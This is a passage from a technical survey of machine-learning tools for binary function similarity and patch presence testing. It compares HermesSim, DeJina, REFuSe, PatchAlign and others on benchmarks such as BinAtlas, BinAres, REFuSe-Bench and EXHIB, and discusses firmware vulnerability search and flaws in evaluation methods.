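L = max(0, 0.9 − cos(match)) + max(0, cos(non-match) − 0.1)

It penalises a match until the cosine reaches 0.9 and a non-match until the cosine falls to 0.1.

On x64 code (64-bit x86) from different compilers and optimization levels, HermesSim ranked the true match first for 48.1% of queries in pools of 10,000, compared with 31.4% for jTrans. He and colleagues had retrained jTrans on their data, but its score was still half what its developers reported for pools of the same size, which shows how much a score depends on the test set. When the processor also varied, HermesSim scored 43.8% and the graph matching network 10.5%.

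He and colleagues also repeated this last test with simpler inputs, leaving the rest of the system alone as far as possible:

| Input to the network | Recall@1, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Control-flow graph, with a text model for each block | 33.7% |
| Graph of instructions with data edges only | 37.4% |
| Control edges added | 38.6% |
| Effect edges added | 40.1% |
| Instructions split into operations and operands | 41.3% |
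| Registers and other temporary storage removed | 43.8% |

Tracking data flow accounts for the largest single gain, and discarding information in the last step also helps. Some of the improvement also comes from the team's new way of combining the node vectors into one vector for the function. With the best existing method in its place, the full graph scored only 38.4%.

Precomputing the vectors saves time on each search. Building the graphs for a thousand functions took 3.2 seconds and embedding them took 0.35 seconds, while comparing a query with a thousand stored vectors took 1.5 milliseconds. At those rates, preparing a million functions would take about an hour, and each query after that would take about 1.5 seconds, even without an index.

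He and colleagues then searched 62,605 functions from 12 firmware images for copies of ten vulnerable functions. Of the 85 copies, 46 came from identical source code and 39 from slightly different versions. A tool found a copy if it ranked that copy above every less similar function. HermesSim missed about five of the 85 on average, and the graph matching network missed 48. The gap was widest for the 43 copies built for a different processor from the query. HermesSim found about 38 of these, and the matching network found two. The team had identified the copies by reading the top 20 results from each tool, so the count leaves out any copy that every tool ranked lower than that.

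### DeJina: decompiled code

A decompiler already does some of what HermesSim's graph does, since its output has variables in place of registers. Shi and colleagues reasoned that a model made for source code could therefore learn to compare decompiled functions. They built DeJina by taking jina-embeddings-v2-base-code, a public model that turns source code into vectors, and training it further on matching and non-matching pairs of decompiled functions.

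The two forms of Flake's function still differ when they reach DeJina because only the long one has a loop. Both keep the constant 100 but lose their registers and instruction order. The model should cope well with a change of processor, but any decompiler mistakes carry over into its input, a risk that the raw-byte model REFuSe avoids. To save computing time, Shi and colleagues limited the input to 1,024 tokens, so the end of a long function may be cut off. They also trained DeJina only on code compiled without inlining, although vendors' compilers normally inline.

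The team built DeJina to add to their own comparison of nine tools, which included a firmware search through 3.7 million functions. DeJina's scores come from that comparison.

### Language models as checkers

All the embedding models produce a ranked list that someone has to read. Fu and colleagues found that even the graph-based models, which did best at finding similar functions in their tests, sometimes give unrelated functions similar vectors, a problem called "embedding collision". To establish the correct answers for 54 vulnerable functions, three security experts working with Shi and colleagues spent more than 300 hours inspecting more than 10,000 functions. Shi and colleagues list less laborious and more reliable checking among the field's open problems.

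A large language model could do part of this reading by taking the query and a candidate together, judging whether they match and explaining why. Fan and colleagues point to Co²FuLL, which finds candidates with a conventional similarity search and then uses a language model to verify and explain them. Li and colleagues proposed the same two-step approach for the graph matching network. Comparing each of 54 queries with its top 50 candidates takes 2,700 comparisons, whereas comparing each query with the whole pool of 3.7 million functions would take about 200 million.

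An explanation gives the analyst specific claims to check against the code, such as a missing test on the length of an input. But the language model can only check candidates that the search returns. If it reads the top 50 and the true match is ranked 60th, it will miss the match.

How much such a checker helps is still poorly measured. The 2025 comparison by Shi and colleagues covers nine tools that all stop at the ranked list, and it leaves out methods that reorder another tool's results. The 2026 benchmark by Fan and colleagues also covers nine models, but it leaves systems based on large language models to future work. They warn that results may depend on the version of the language model and the wording of the prompt, and that the test functions may have been in its training data. OpenSSL's source code and security notices, for example, have been public for years, so a language model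 might recognise a well-known flaw from memory without comparing the two functions. That would still help someone checking a router for old copies of OpenSSL, but the score would be a poor guide to how the same checker would do on a manufacturer's private code.

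## BinAtlas and BinAres: nine tools tested across compilers and on real firmware

Most teams test a new search tool on their own data, so the published scores are hard to compare. In 2025, Shi and colleagues compared nine tools under the same conditions: Gemini, the graph matching network (GMN), jTrans, CLAP, HermesSim, their own DeJina, and three older models that treat instructions as text (Asm2Vec, SAFE and PalmTree). They built two collections, BinAtlas and BinAres. BinAtlas contains open-source programs that they compiled themselves, so they knew the right answer to every query. BinAres contains firmware from real devices, compiled with unknown settings.

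### Changing the compiler settings

BinAtlas contains 12,453 binaries in 320 configurations, which combine five optimization levels, two compilers in two versions each, four processor types in 32-bit and 64-bit form, and inlining on or off. After the usual removal of functions with fewer than five blocks, 7.3 million of the 27.8 million functions remained. The team trained on some projects, such as SQLite and curl, and tested on others, such as OpenSSL and PuTTY, so that a tool could not score well by recognising a program from its training. The exception is CLAP, which the team used as released. Its developers had trained it on Ubuntu packages, which probably include OpenSSL.

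For each test, the team picked 1,000 functions, used one compiled version of each as the query, and placed a second version in a pool of 10,000. The table gives each tool's recall@1, and each column names the setting that differed between the two versions. Inlining was off. A dash means the tool cannot compare code across processors.

| Tool | Optimization level | Compiler | 32 or 64 bits | Processor | All settings mixed |
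|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeJina | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| HermesSim | 94.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| CLAP | 83.8% | 81.6% | 25.4% | – | – |
| GMN | 64.7% | 75.3% | 76.8% | 61.3% | 45.0% |
| jTrans | 56.9% | 56.8% | 5.8% | – | – |
| PalmTree | 42.8% | 41.7% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Gemini | 42.1% | 48.3% | 30.3% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| SAFE | 17.7% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
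| Asm2Vec | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

DeJina and HermesSim lead in every column. Both translate the machine code into a form that depends little on the processor before a neural network processes it. Scores of 90.0% and 88.5% differ by only 15 queries in 1,000, which is too few to show which tool is better.

The text models do worst when they compare a 32-bit version of a function with a 64-bit one. The 64-bit form of x86 has more registers, under different names, and accesses memory differently, so the same function becomes different text. CLAP drops from 84% to 25% and jTrans from 57% to 6%. GMN, which uses instruction types and ignores register names, scores 77%.

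Gemini scores higher with everything mixed (15.4%) than with only the processor changed (4.6%). This is probably because the mixed test pairs versions at random, so some pairs share a processor. CLAP's scores fit this explanation. In a further test on x86 code, the number of bits, the compiler and the optimization level all varied at random, so about half the pairs should have had the same number of bits. CLAP scored 53.8%, about halfway between its results with the same and with different numbers of bits.

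Vendors rarely ship code compiled at optimization level O0 or O1. When Shi and colleagues left those levels out of the mixed test, Gemini rose to 24.5% and GMN to 59.7%, while the two leaders gained one or two points. Asm2Vec's near-zero scores may be due more to the public version of the software than to its design. Fu and colleagues also found Asm2Vec near the bottom of their 2024 comparison.

### Unequal inlining

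With inlining on, recall@1 in the mixed test fell to 84.7% for DeJina and 81.4% for HermesSim. Inlining mattered most when the optimization level changed, lowering HermesSim's score from 94.6% to 88.3%. When only the processor changed, its score rose slightly, from 93.6% without inlining to 94.7% with it. Compilers inline different functions at different optimization levels, but changing the processor seems to affect their inlining choices much less.

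Shi and colleagues measured how much inlining makes two versions of a function differ. They counted the instructions that the compiler had copied into only one version and divided by the versions' average length. They left out code copied into both versions because it doesn't make them differ. Suppose one version has 100 instructions, including 30 from a helper function that the other version lacks. The other has 140, including 42 from a different helper that the first lacks. The measure is (30 + 42) / 120, or 60%.

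The measure averaged 24% over all queries. Of the 1,000 queries where only the optimization level changed, HermesSim left the true match out of its top 10 for 66, and DeJina for 55. More than 80% of these failures involved unequal inlining, and in those cases the measure averaged 73% for HermesSim and 78% for DeJina. Neither tool failed on any of the roughly 190 queries where both versions had inlined the same functions. The two best tools therefore cope with a moderate amount of extra code and fail when most of the code differs. Weaker tools fail with smaller differences, and often for other reasons.

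Training only on code without inlining may have made the loss larger than necessary. The team thought training on inlined code might help, but doubted that the gain would carry over to functions with other inlining patterns.

### Larger pools

The other main cause of error is pool size, since a larger pool contains more wrong functions that can outscore the true match. Without inlining, increasing the pool from 10,000 to 100,000 functions lowered recall@1 in the mixed test from 90.0% to 84.4% for DeJina, from 88.5% to 83.0% for HermesSim and from 45.0% to 32.6% for GMN.

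With inlining on as well, DeJina reached 77.8% and HermesSim 75.0%. Scores dropped fastest as the pool grew to about 20,000 functions, then more slowly. Most earlier studies used pools of no more than 10,000 functions. The BinAres pool is nearly 37 times the size of the largest pool in these tests.

### Combining two tools by vote

Two tools are worth combining only if they fail on different queries. Shi and colleagues checked this on the x86 test with varying bits, compilers and optimization levels, this time with inlining on. HermesSim failed to rank a correct match in the top 10 for 91 queries and DeJina for 78. Both tools failed on 47 of the same queries.

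The team read all of these failures by hand. Unequal inlining explained 42 of the 47 shared failures. HermesSim failed alone on 44 queries, 17 of them because the optimizer had rearranged the function's control flow, which changes the graph that HermesSim builds. DeJina failed alone on 31. In four of these, the decompiler produced no usable code, and in another four, one compiler used instructions that process several values at once, which look very different once decompiled. But DeJina can use the names and text strings that survive in decompiled code to tell apart functions with similar structures.

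The team combined the tools with a vote. Functions that both tools return come first, ordered by average rank, followed by functions that only one tool returns. If one tool lists A, B, C, D and the other lists D, A, E, C, the combined order is A, D, C, B, E.

On the x86 test, the vote raised recall@1 from 86.9% for DeJina alone to 88.7% for the pair. GMN and CLAP gained more, reaching 66.2% together compared with 52.9% for GMN alone. But combining HermesSim with the much weaker CLAP lowered the MRR by six points, and adding a third tool to a successful pair never helped. Shi and colleagues concluded that paired tools should represent code differently and perform about equally well. They inferred this rule from the x86 results, so those results are weak evidence for it.

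### Searching real firmware

BinAres contains 58 firmware images from 13 vendors, including ASUS and Cisco, with 12,291 binaries and 3,676,923 functions for MIPS and ARM processors. The queries were 54 functions with known flaws from nine open-source libraries, including OpenSSL, SQLite and Zlib. They were compiled for 64-bit x86, so every search had to match functions across different processor types. Experts preparing the answers found 1,442 homologous functions, with 1 to 72 per query and an average of 27.

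Because each query had so many correct answers, the team measured precision (the share of listed functions that are homologous) as well as recall. They left out Gemini, SAFE and the tools that cannot work across processors, and tested the remaining three tools and the best pair.

| Tool | Top 10: precision / recall | Top 25: precision / recall | Top 50: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | 26.9% / 9.2% | 19.6% / 16.0% | 14.3% / 22.5% |
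| DeJina | 70.2% / 43.3% | 55.9% / 65.7% | 38.9% / 80.7% |
| HermesSim | 71.3% / 45.4% | 55.6% / 67.8% | 36.7% / 78.5% |
| DeJina and HermesSim | 77.4% / 48.7% | 63.6% / 75.9% | 45.0% / 91.9% |

The pair did better than either of its tools alone at every list length. The paper also reports the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. In the top 25, the pair had an F1 of 58.5% and HermesSim 51.6%. The paper highlights a 13.4% improvement, which is this difference of 6.9 percentage points relative to HermesSim's score.

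The recall figures average over queries, so a function with two copies counts as much as one with seventy. Recall is lower if every copy counts equally. A precision of 63.6% over 54 lists of 25 means that the pair found about 860 of the 1,442 homologous functions, or 60%. Lists of 50 would raise this to about 1,215, or 84%, but an analyst would have to read twice as many candidates. Even these figures may be too high, because the experts checked only functions with the same name as the query and each tool's top 100 results. The total of 1,442 would therefore leave out any unnamed copy that every tool ranked below 100.

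Every tool did worse with a fixed similarity score as the cut-off than with its top 25 matches, even when the team chose the best cut-off for each tool after seeing the results. The best cut-off was 0.49 for HermesSim, 0.79 for DeJina and 0.98 for GMN.

### Similar functions and vulnerable functions

The team checked a random sample of 500 confirmed homologous functions that the best tool had found. Only 280, or 56%, contained the flaw. The others either already had the fix or came from a version older than the flaw.

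For a single query, the pair's top 25 would contain about 16 homologous functions (25 × 0.636), of which about 9 would be vulnerable (16 × 0.56). The analyst would also read about 7 copies without the flaw and about 9 unrelated functions. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 56% comes from a separate sample and the share of vulnerable copies probably varies a good deal between flaws.

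Shi and colleagues also examined 500 functions that the pair had ranked highly despite their different source code. Only one had a similar flaw, an incorrect check of a library call's return value. Some of the others did related jobs, such as processing images, but lacked the flaw. The search finds copies of a flawed function but rarely finds the same mistake in code that someone else wrote.

### An earlier search for ten OpenSSL flaws

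Fu and colleagues had run a smaller vulnerability search in 2024, with worse results. They looked for ten flawed OpenSSL functions in ten firmware images from D-Link, TP-Link, Tuya and Trendnet. Their search was easier in one respect, because they compiled the queries for ARM, the devices' processor type, at the two optimization levels vendors use most. They tested five tools and checked the top 10 results from each.

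The best of the five was a version of Gemini that replaces the hand-picked counts with learned descriptions of the instructions. It found 24 vulnerable functions, while the worst tool found four. Because there were at least ten results for each of the ten flaws, at most about a quarter of the best tool's results were vulnerable.

Fu and colleagues also found that no single cut-off score worked for every flaw. The seven functions with one flaw scored between 0.80 and 0.93, while the top ten results for another flaw all scored above 0.9 and none was vulnerable. A cut-off low enough to catch all seven would also accept the ten false matches.

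They trace many of these errors to embedding collision, in which the vectors of quite different blocks add up to similar totals. In one case, Gemini gave nearly the same embedding to an OpenSSL function with 48 blocks and an unrelated one with 92. The team examined the wrong answers in the top five results of 100 queries and attributed 95% of them to this effect. The other 5% were correct matches that had been renamed. A crude filter that checked the two functions for matching blocks raised the Gemini variant's precision from 42% to 54% in a test across processors, with little change in recall.

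The study also shows how much a score depends on the contents of the pool. In one test, the model BinaryAI ranked a correct function first for 99.8% of queries when the pool contained the query function itself, but for only 28.6% after the team removed such exact copies. The same model had the highest AUC, 0.992, but only 32% of its top five results were correct.

Finding whole libraries was easier. Fu and colleagues searched the same images for two open-source packages, BusyBox and OpenSSL, to detect breaches of their licences. For each candidate binary, they averaged the best match score for each library function, so a few wrong matches had little effect on the average. BinaryAI ranked the right binary first in 15 of 37 cases and usually within the top three.

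### Testing for the fix itself

A patch presence test checks whether a binary contains the published fix for a flaw. Fixes are often tiny. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing*, give the example of CVE-2013-6449, an OpenSSL flaw. The fixed code reads a connection's protocol version from a different place and checks whether it equals TLS 1.2, instead of whether it is at least TLS 1.2. The rest of the function is unchanged.

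Similarity search tends to miss the small differences between vulnerable and patched functions. CLAP classed nearly all of them as vulnerable when the team used it to tell the two apart.

A test that treats a missing fix as a sign of a flaw can wrongly flag versions of a program that predate the flaw, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *VulMatch*. If a flaw appeared in the third version and the developers fixed it after the sixth, the first two versions contain neither the flaw nor the fix. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for the vulnerable code as well.

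They also showed that compilers make it harder to compare code before and after a fix. In one function from the file-transfer program curl, a fix changed or added five blocks of machine code, but only two corresponded to changed lines of source. The compiler had altered the other three as a side effect. When the team reproduced earlier tools that compare two binaries directly, about 40% of the instructions those tools linked to a flaw were unrelated to it.

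*PS³* (2023) handles the differences compilers introduce by comparing what the code does. It steps through a function with symbols in place of actual numbers and records the effects, so different instruction sequences that do the same thing give the same result. On 3,631 tests, its F1 score was 33% higher than that of earlier tools. Its main limitation is that someone must first locate the function.

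In optimized code, the function may not exist separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Then Reason*, rebuilt the PS³ tests as 496 optimized binaries, half patched and half vulnerable, covering 62 flaws. In more than a quarter of the binaries, PS³ could not find the function by name, mostly because the compiler had inlined it into another function.

PatchAlign works on stripped binaries and doesn't need the function's location. It cuts every function into overlapping pieces and embeds each piece with a model derived from CLAP, so a flawed function can match part of a larger function it was inlined into. It also compares the functions that call the code and those it calls. The right function appeared among the top 10 candidates in 97.5% of searches.

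A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then discards unrelated candidates and compares the remaining code with a vulnerable and a patched build of the same function. PatchAlign classified 97.2% of the binaries correctly with decompiled code and 94.0% with machine code. PS³ classified 70.0% correctly and React, a test from 2024, 74.6%, even though both had binaries that still contained the function names.

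Wang and colleagues also gave React the locations that PatchAlign had found. The number of binaries in which React had no function to test fell from 125 to 9. Its accuracy rose only to 76.0%, mainly because it wrongly flagged many more patched binaries as vulnerable.

With decompiled code, PatchAlign's 468 definite verdicts were all correct. Its 14 errors came from binaries where it found no matching function, which it counts as unaffected, or where it could not decide. In one of these cases, Ghidra had attached the wrong names to the fields of an OpenSSL data structure, which led the language model to reject the right function. When the model used the machine code instead, it accepted the function and gave the correct verdict.

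Testing one binary for one flaw with PatchAlign takes about half an hour of processing and costs about 7 cents. Testing all 12,291 binaries in BinAres for 54 flaws would take more than 660,000 tests and cost about $46,000, so a cheaper search still has to narrow down the candidates first. PatchAlign also needs someone to compile a vulnerable and a patched version of the program for each flaw, which often fails when old code depends on old tools. The workload is also growing. *Fine-Grained 1-Day Vulnerability Detection in Binaries via Patch Code Localization* (2025) reports that the number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 7,928 to 29,065 over a decade.

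### Working from source code

Several newer tests skip compiling the fix and compare its source code with decompiled code from the device. *Lares* (2025) did this with a language model and a solver, a program that can prove whether two logical formulas are equivalent. The solver could handle only 20% of the cases, and the language model decided the rest.

Li and colleagues presented its successor, SyLares, in October 2026. SyLares uses the language model only to find the relevant lines and translate them into formulas, and every verdict comes from the solver. The OpenSSL example shows why translation is needed. The decompiled code combines the version number with 771, the code for TLS 1.2, using an operation called exclusive-or. The result is zero only when the two numbers are equal, so the expression tests for equality, as the patched source does.

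SyLares had an average F1 score of 0.83 across optimized and unoptimized x86 code, compared with 0.77 for Lares and 0.68 for PS³. The score of PS³ fell from 0.83 on unoptimized code to between 0.62 and 0.64 on optimized code. When the language model produced the verdict instead of the solver, SyLares's score fell to 0.68. But the solver depends on an accurate translation, and translation errors still cause about a fifth of the failures.

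To check whether the language model was relying on fixes it had seen in training, the team added 400 cases based on flaws disclosed after October 2024, and the score hardly changed. Unlike PatchAlign, SyLares relies on another tool to find the function, so its scores don't include that tool's errors.

*Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, November 2026) presents SBind, a tool that uses no learned model. SBind turns source code and decompiled code into sequences of basic operations, such as reading memory, testing a condition or calling another function. It then checks whether the binary contains the source's operations in the same order, allowing extra operations in between because an inlined function's code is mixed in with its caller's. SBind ranked the right function first in 77.9% of 32,008 searches in stripped binaries. The figure for inlined functions was about 49%.

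SBind correctly classified 152 of 208 stripped binaries covering 26 known flaws, with an F1 score of 0.70. It missed 38 of the 104 vulnerable binaries. It did worst on the video program FFmpeg, where it detected only 4 of 24 vulnerable binaries.

Yang and colleagues also re-ran SBridge, the strongest earlier tool of this kind, and found that its published evaluation had overstated its accuracy. The reported recall@1 on stripped binaries was about 71%, but this left out 6,236 searches for which the tool returned nothing. Counting these as misses lowered the figure to 57%. The evaluation had also counted ties for first place as successes. In one search, 185 of 534 candidates shared the top score, which would leave an analyst with 185 functions to read. Counting ties as misses as well lowered the figure to 46%. SBridge's developers have acknowledged the problems.

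Jingyi Shi, who led the BinAtlas study, also leads the team that built XLoc, which returns a yes or no for each candidate instead of a ranking. According to SPLASH (2026), a conference on programming and software, XLoc uses a language model to rewrite source code so that it resembles decompiled code. It also works out in advance which other functions an analyst might confuse with the target and how they differ from it. In tests on 196 flaws and 756 binaries, it located the right function up to 84.4% of the time.

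Most of these results come from PC processors and a few well-known open-source projects. PatchAlign works only on 64-bit x86 code. Yang and colleagues tested SBind's function search on both 64-bit x86 and ARM, but tested its verdicts on known flaws only on 64-bit x86. SyLares scored 0.74 on ARM. None of the three teams tested MIPS, which many of the routers in BinAres use.

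## REFuSe-Bench and EXHIB: do the scores carry over to unfamiliar programs?

BinAtlas and BinAres consist mostly of well-known open-source libraries and router firmware that reuses them. A model trained on such code may not do as well on an unknown Windows program or a fresh malware sample. REFuSe-Bench, from 2024, and EXHIB, from April 2026, are benchmarks (shared test collections for comparing models) that address this problem. Both build on a 2022 comparison by Marcelli and colleagues, the first large one to put many methods through the same tests.

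### The first common comparison

By 2022 researchers had published more than a hundred papers on function similarity, and nobody could say which method was best. Marcelli and colleagues noted that only 12 of the 61 methods in an earlier survey came with their software. Even that software was often incomplete, differed from the method in the paper, or ran only on its developers' own data. Each team chose its own test programs and measures, and usually compared its tool with one or two earlier ones. Sometimes it compared the tool only with its own previous one.

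The team put ten methods, from simple hashes to neural networks, into one framework with the same disassembler and test pairs. They rewrote Zeek and Asm2Vec from scratch. They used Trex as its developers had released it, because retraining it would have taken too much computation. BinaryAI's developers, at the Chinese company Tencent, ran the model on the team's data.

With processors, compilers and optimization levels all mixed, most of the learned embedding models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.87, smaller differences than their papers had claimed. The embedding network of Li and colleagues scored highest. Elaborate inputs also mattered less than expected. Replacing Gemini's hand-picked measurements with counts of the 200 most common instruction types left the AUC at about 0.81 and cut the time to process a hundred functions from 7.2 seconds to 1.7.

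BinaryAI was the exception, with an AUC of 0.98 on a subset without MIPS code. It ranked the true match first for 83% of queries on that subset, compared with 52% for the network of Li and colleagues. Marcelli and colleagues wanted independent confirmation, but the 2024 tests of BinaryAI by Fu and colleagues gave mixed results.

A small firmware trial showed how an average score can hide bad results. The team searched a router's encryption library for four vulnerable OpenSSL functions, using queries compiled for 32-bit PCs. Gemini ranked the correct functions 1st, 3rd, 155th and 432nd. Its MRR@10 was 0.33, the same as if it had ranked all four third. An analyst would have found two of the functions almost at once and would probably never have reached the other two.

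The 2022 tests were easier than a real search. Each true match competed with only 100 wrong candidates, and the team had tried to turn inlining off. The test portion of the main dataset also covered only two projects, the network scanner Nmap and the theorem prover Z3, according to the conference slides of Saul and colleagues, who reused it.

Later teams kept using the 2022 collection, but the choice of test data can change a score a great deal. HermesSim's recall@1 was about twice as high on BinAtlas as on that collection when compilation settings were mixed and the pool held 10,000 functions.

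### Objections to the earlier tests

*Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* (Saul, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists six ways tests differed from real use. Two concern data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training. Many teams had split the functions of a single program between the training and test sets. A model can then score better by using patterns specific to one programmer or one build, which don't help when a user applies it to a new program.

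Separating whole projects does not fully solve this, because programmers copy code from one another. The team found functions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and from open-source repositories in many projects. The compiler also adds shared code. One small error-handling function appeared in more than 783,000 of the 807,133 Windows binaries the team built.

Saul and colleagues also objected that papers often don't explain how they decide that two compiled functions are "the same", although this choice can change the score several-fold. They criticized switching off inlining, since nearly all software ships with it, and the shortage of programs for Windows, the system malware analysts deal with most. The median model had been trained on about 3,700 binaries, almost none of them for Windows.

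The last objection is that a researcher who builds a pool of 100 or 10,000 functions and makes sure it contains the true match is using knowledge that an analyst doesn't have. In the team's collection of common Windows libraries, the smallest library had 217 functions and the largest had 74,736, more than seven times the largest pool that jTrans supports. Cutting the pool to 100 on that collection could raise a model's score by 53%.

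### REFuSe, a model of raw bytes

To train and test on Windows code, Saul and colleagues collected 165,706 C and C++ projects from GitHub and compiled them with Microsoft's compiler in 17 configurations. They named the dataset Assemblage, after the system that built it. They put every build of a project on the same side of the train-test split, kept the most common functions to one side, and removed exact duplicates. That left about 97.7 million functions for training and 24.5 million for testing.

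The rule for common functions applies only to those found in more than half of all the binaries, so a helper function copied into a few thousand projects could still appear in both the training and test sets, in slightly different builds. The team acknowledges that the threshold could be lower. Any remaining overlap would help models trained on Assemblage when they are tested on it.

REFuSe, the team's own model, is deliberately simple. It replaces every byte of a function with eight learned numbers, because bytes with neighbouring values can have unrelated meanings. It then moves through the function in steps of eight bytes, applying learned filters that each respond to a particular pattern, and keeps only each filter's strongest response across the whole function. A final layer turns these maxima into an embedding of 128 numbers, which mainly captures which byte patterns occur, with little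 information about where.

The team trained the network with triplet loss, using cosine distance and a margin of 0.2, and preferred non-matches that were farther away than the match, but by less than the margin. Training took four and a half days on three graphics cards.

The paper's claim that the model needs no disassembly or other preparation is nearly right, but something still has to determine where each function starts and ends. For the malware, the team used Ghidra to extract the functions. If Ghidra misjudges a boundary, REFuSe gets the wrong bytes.

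### Scores on Windows programs and malware

The benchmark has four test sets besides Assemblage. MOTIF is a collection of 3,095 Windows malware files with family names from published threat reports. Common Libraries contains several versions of seven libraries, and each model had to match functions across versions. The other two are the Nmap and Z3 files from 2022 and BinaryCorp, the Linux collection on which jTrans was developed.

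In the table, "Graph network" is the embedding network of Li and colleagues as trained in 2022. The second row shows the same design retrained on Assemblage, and the fourth shows jTrans after further training on 25 million Assemblage functions. BSim is a Ghidra search tool that uses hand-designed features. The plain transformer, like REFuSe, takes raw bytes as input. All figures are MRR.

| Model | Assemblage | MOTIF malware | Common Libraries | Nmap and Z3 | BinaryCorp |
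|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Graph network, retrained | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| jTrans | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| jTrans, further trained | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| BSim | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Plain transformer | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| REFuSe | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

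All of these scores except jTrans's are lower bounds, because the team looked at only the 30 nearest neighbours of each query and counted a zero if none was correct. Counting 1/31 instead usually makes little difference. For example, it raises BSim's score on the malware from 0.143 to 0.150.

REFuSe leads on four of the five sets, and its scores vary the least. Retraining the graph network on Windows code hardly changed its results, so the network's low scores can't be due only to unfamiliar training data. Saul and colleagues conclude that the field has not yet gained much from its complicated inputs, though they expect models that use more expert knowledge to eventually perform best.

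However, the test conditions suit a raw-byte model. Each query is compared with the whole test set, which may contain many correct answers, and only the highest-ranked correct answer counts towards the score. The average project in the 2022 collection exists in 228 builds. For many queries, one correct answer will differ only in coming from the next version of the same compiler, and even a fuzzy hash of raw bytes can handle that difference. The score of 0.68 on Nmap and Z3 therefore doesn't show that REFuSe can match an ARM function to its x86 counterpart. REFuSe was trained only on Windows programs, and nothing in its design makes the bytes of code for two different processors comparable.

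Common Libraries has a similar bias. The team built all 40 binaries with one compiler version, for one processor type, with optimization turned off. This isolates the effect of a library's development over time, as intended, but seems inconsistent with the objection to tests without normal compiler optimizations.

The graph network's score on Nmap and Z3 depends heavily on the size of the candidate pool. In 2022 it had an MRR@10 of 0.52 with everything mixed and 100 wrong candidates per match, but against all 668,400 functions its MRR was 0.05 to 0.08. Many unrelated functions have similar control-flow graphs, and in a pool that large some of them will usually outrank the true match.

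### Why the jTrans rows are not comparable

Saul and colleagues could not easily connect jTrans to their own evaluation code, so they used its developers' code, which gives each query a pool of at most 10,000 functions with exactly one correct answer. The other models searched all the functions, and a query could have many correct answers. The smaller pool raises jTrans's score, while having only one correct answer lowers it.

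The small pool helps jTrans, whose MRR on BinaryCorp fell from 0.95 with a pool of 100 to 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.69 with 10,000. REFuSe searched all 4.8 million BinaryCorp functions and scored 0.47. BinaryCorp is the only column in which REFuSe loses, and it might not have lost if both models had searched pools of the same size.

jTrans is scored against a single correct answer per query, which lowers its results, most of all on malware. MOTIF has no labels for individual functions, so REFuSe-Bench labels every function with its file's family and counts any function from the same family as a match. With 2.44 million functions in 454 families, a query has about 5,400 correct answers on average. REFuSe gets full credit if the nearest neighbour is any of these, even a near-identical copy of the query from another sample of the same malware.

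In a jTrans pool, only one function from the family counts as the correct match. If the evaluation code picked that function by label alone, it could be any function in the family. For example, the query might encrypt a file while the "match" opens a network connection, and no similarity model should pair them.

The published figures fit this explanation. With a pool of 100 functions, jTrans had an MRR of 0.54 on Assemblage and 0.12 on MOTIF. Its MOTIF recall figures for the smaller pools are all multiples of 1/397, which suggests that only 397 queries were drawn from a collection of more than two million functions. The team's explanation, that jTrans fails to generalise to malware, may still be partly true, but the gap between 0.68 and 0.10 is poor evidence for it.

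The other rows of the MOTIF column are more informative because those models followed the same rules as REFuSe. The graph network reached 0.59 even though it can't process programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform. BSim scored 0.14 and needed about 24 minutes of processor time per file to extract its features. For REFuSe, the nearest function came from the right family for 62% of queries, and at least one of the nearest ten did for 79%. Family matching is useful for linking samples that share code, but it doesn't measure how often the model finds the same function.

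### One model, four sets of labels

The choice of labels had an even larger effect than the choice of model. In Assemblage, Saul and colleagues first treated two functions as the same only if they had the same full name and came from the same project. Under this rule, REFuSe had an MRR of 0.088. Many of its "errors" were correct matches to the same function in another project, or to a version of it that handled a different type of text character.

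The team scored the same model again under looser rules:

| Rule for counting two functions as the same | MRR |
|---|---|
| Same project, same name, same data types | 0.088 |
| Same project and name, any data types | 0.130 |
| Any project, same name and data types | 0.615 |
| Any project, same name, any data types | 0.731 |

For the same model and test functions, scores under the strictest and loosest rules differ by 0.64, while the best and worst models in the Assemblage column differ by 0.45. That column uses the third rule, which the team chose because it resembles the labels used for the other models.

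The loose rules also accept some wrong matches. Almost every C program has a function called main, and the third and fourth rules count these as matches even when the programs are unrelated, so some of the gain from 0.088 probably comes from false matches. The right figure depends on the purpose. The project a known copy came from doesn't matter to someone identifying a standard library function in an unknown program, but it does matter to someone looking for one developer's code.

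The team used stricter labels for training, where a false match does more harm. Each function in a training batch has exactly one partner, and if that partner is really a different function, the network learns to treat unrelated code as similar. Giving two copies of one function different labels is less of a problem, because with almost nine million labels the copies will rarely end up in the same batch.

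Functions with the same name in different projects counted as the same only if every copy was at most 25 bytes long, the name had at least 100 characters, or the compiled sizes were nearly equal. The team set these limits by looking at samples, and says that finding less laborious ways to label functions is still an open problem.

### EXHIB's five datasets

EXHIB groups its test data by why two versions of a function differ. In its standard, firmware and malware sets, the source code is the same but the compiler or processor changes. An obfuscated set contains programs deliberately changed to make analysis harder. In the last set, different people wrote their own source code for the same task. Fan and colleagues at Ohio State University call these low-level, mid-level and high-level differences, and point out that earlier studies tested little beyond low-level differences.

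The standard set has 1.6 million functions from 181 libraries, but the firmware set has only 19,794 (7,697 for testing), the malware set 6,225 (1,438 for testing) and the independently written set 4,165 (1,251 for testing).

The nine models include two older hashing tools: FCatalog, which hashes raw bytes, and FunctionSimSearch, which hashes control-flow graphs and instructions. Trex is a transformer that first trains on short recorded runs of code, and Zeek compares fragments of a function's data flow. The table gives each model's AUC on each set, and the column headings show what differed between the two versions.

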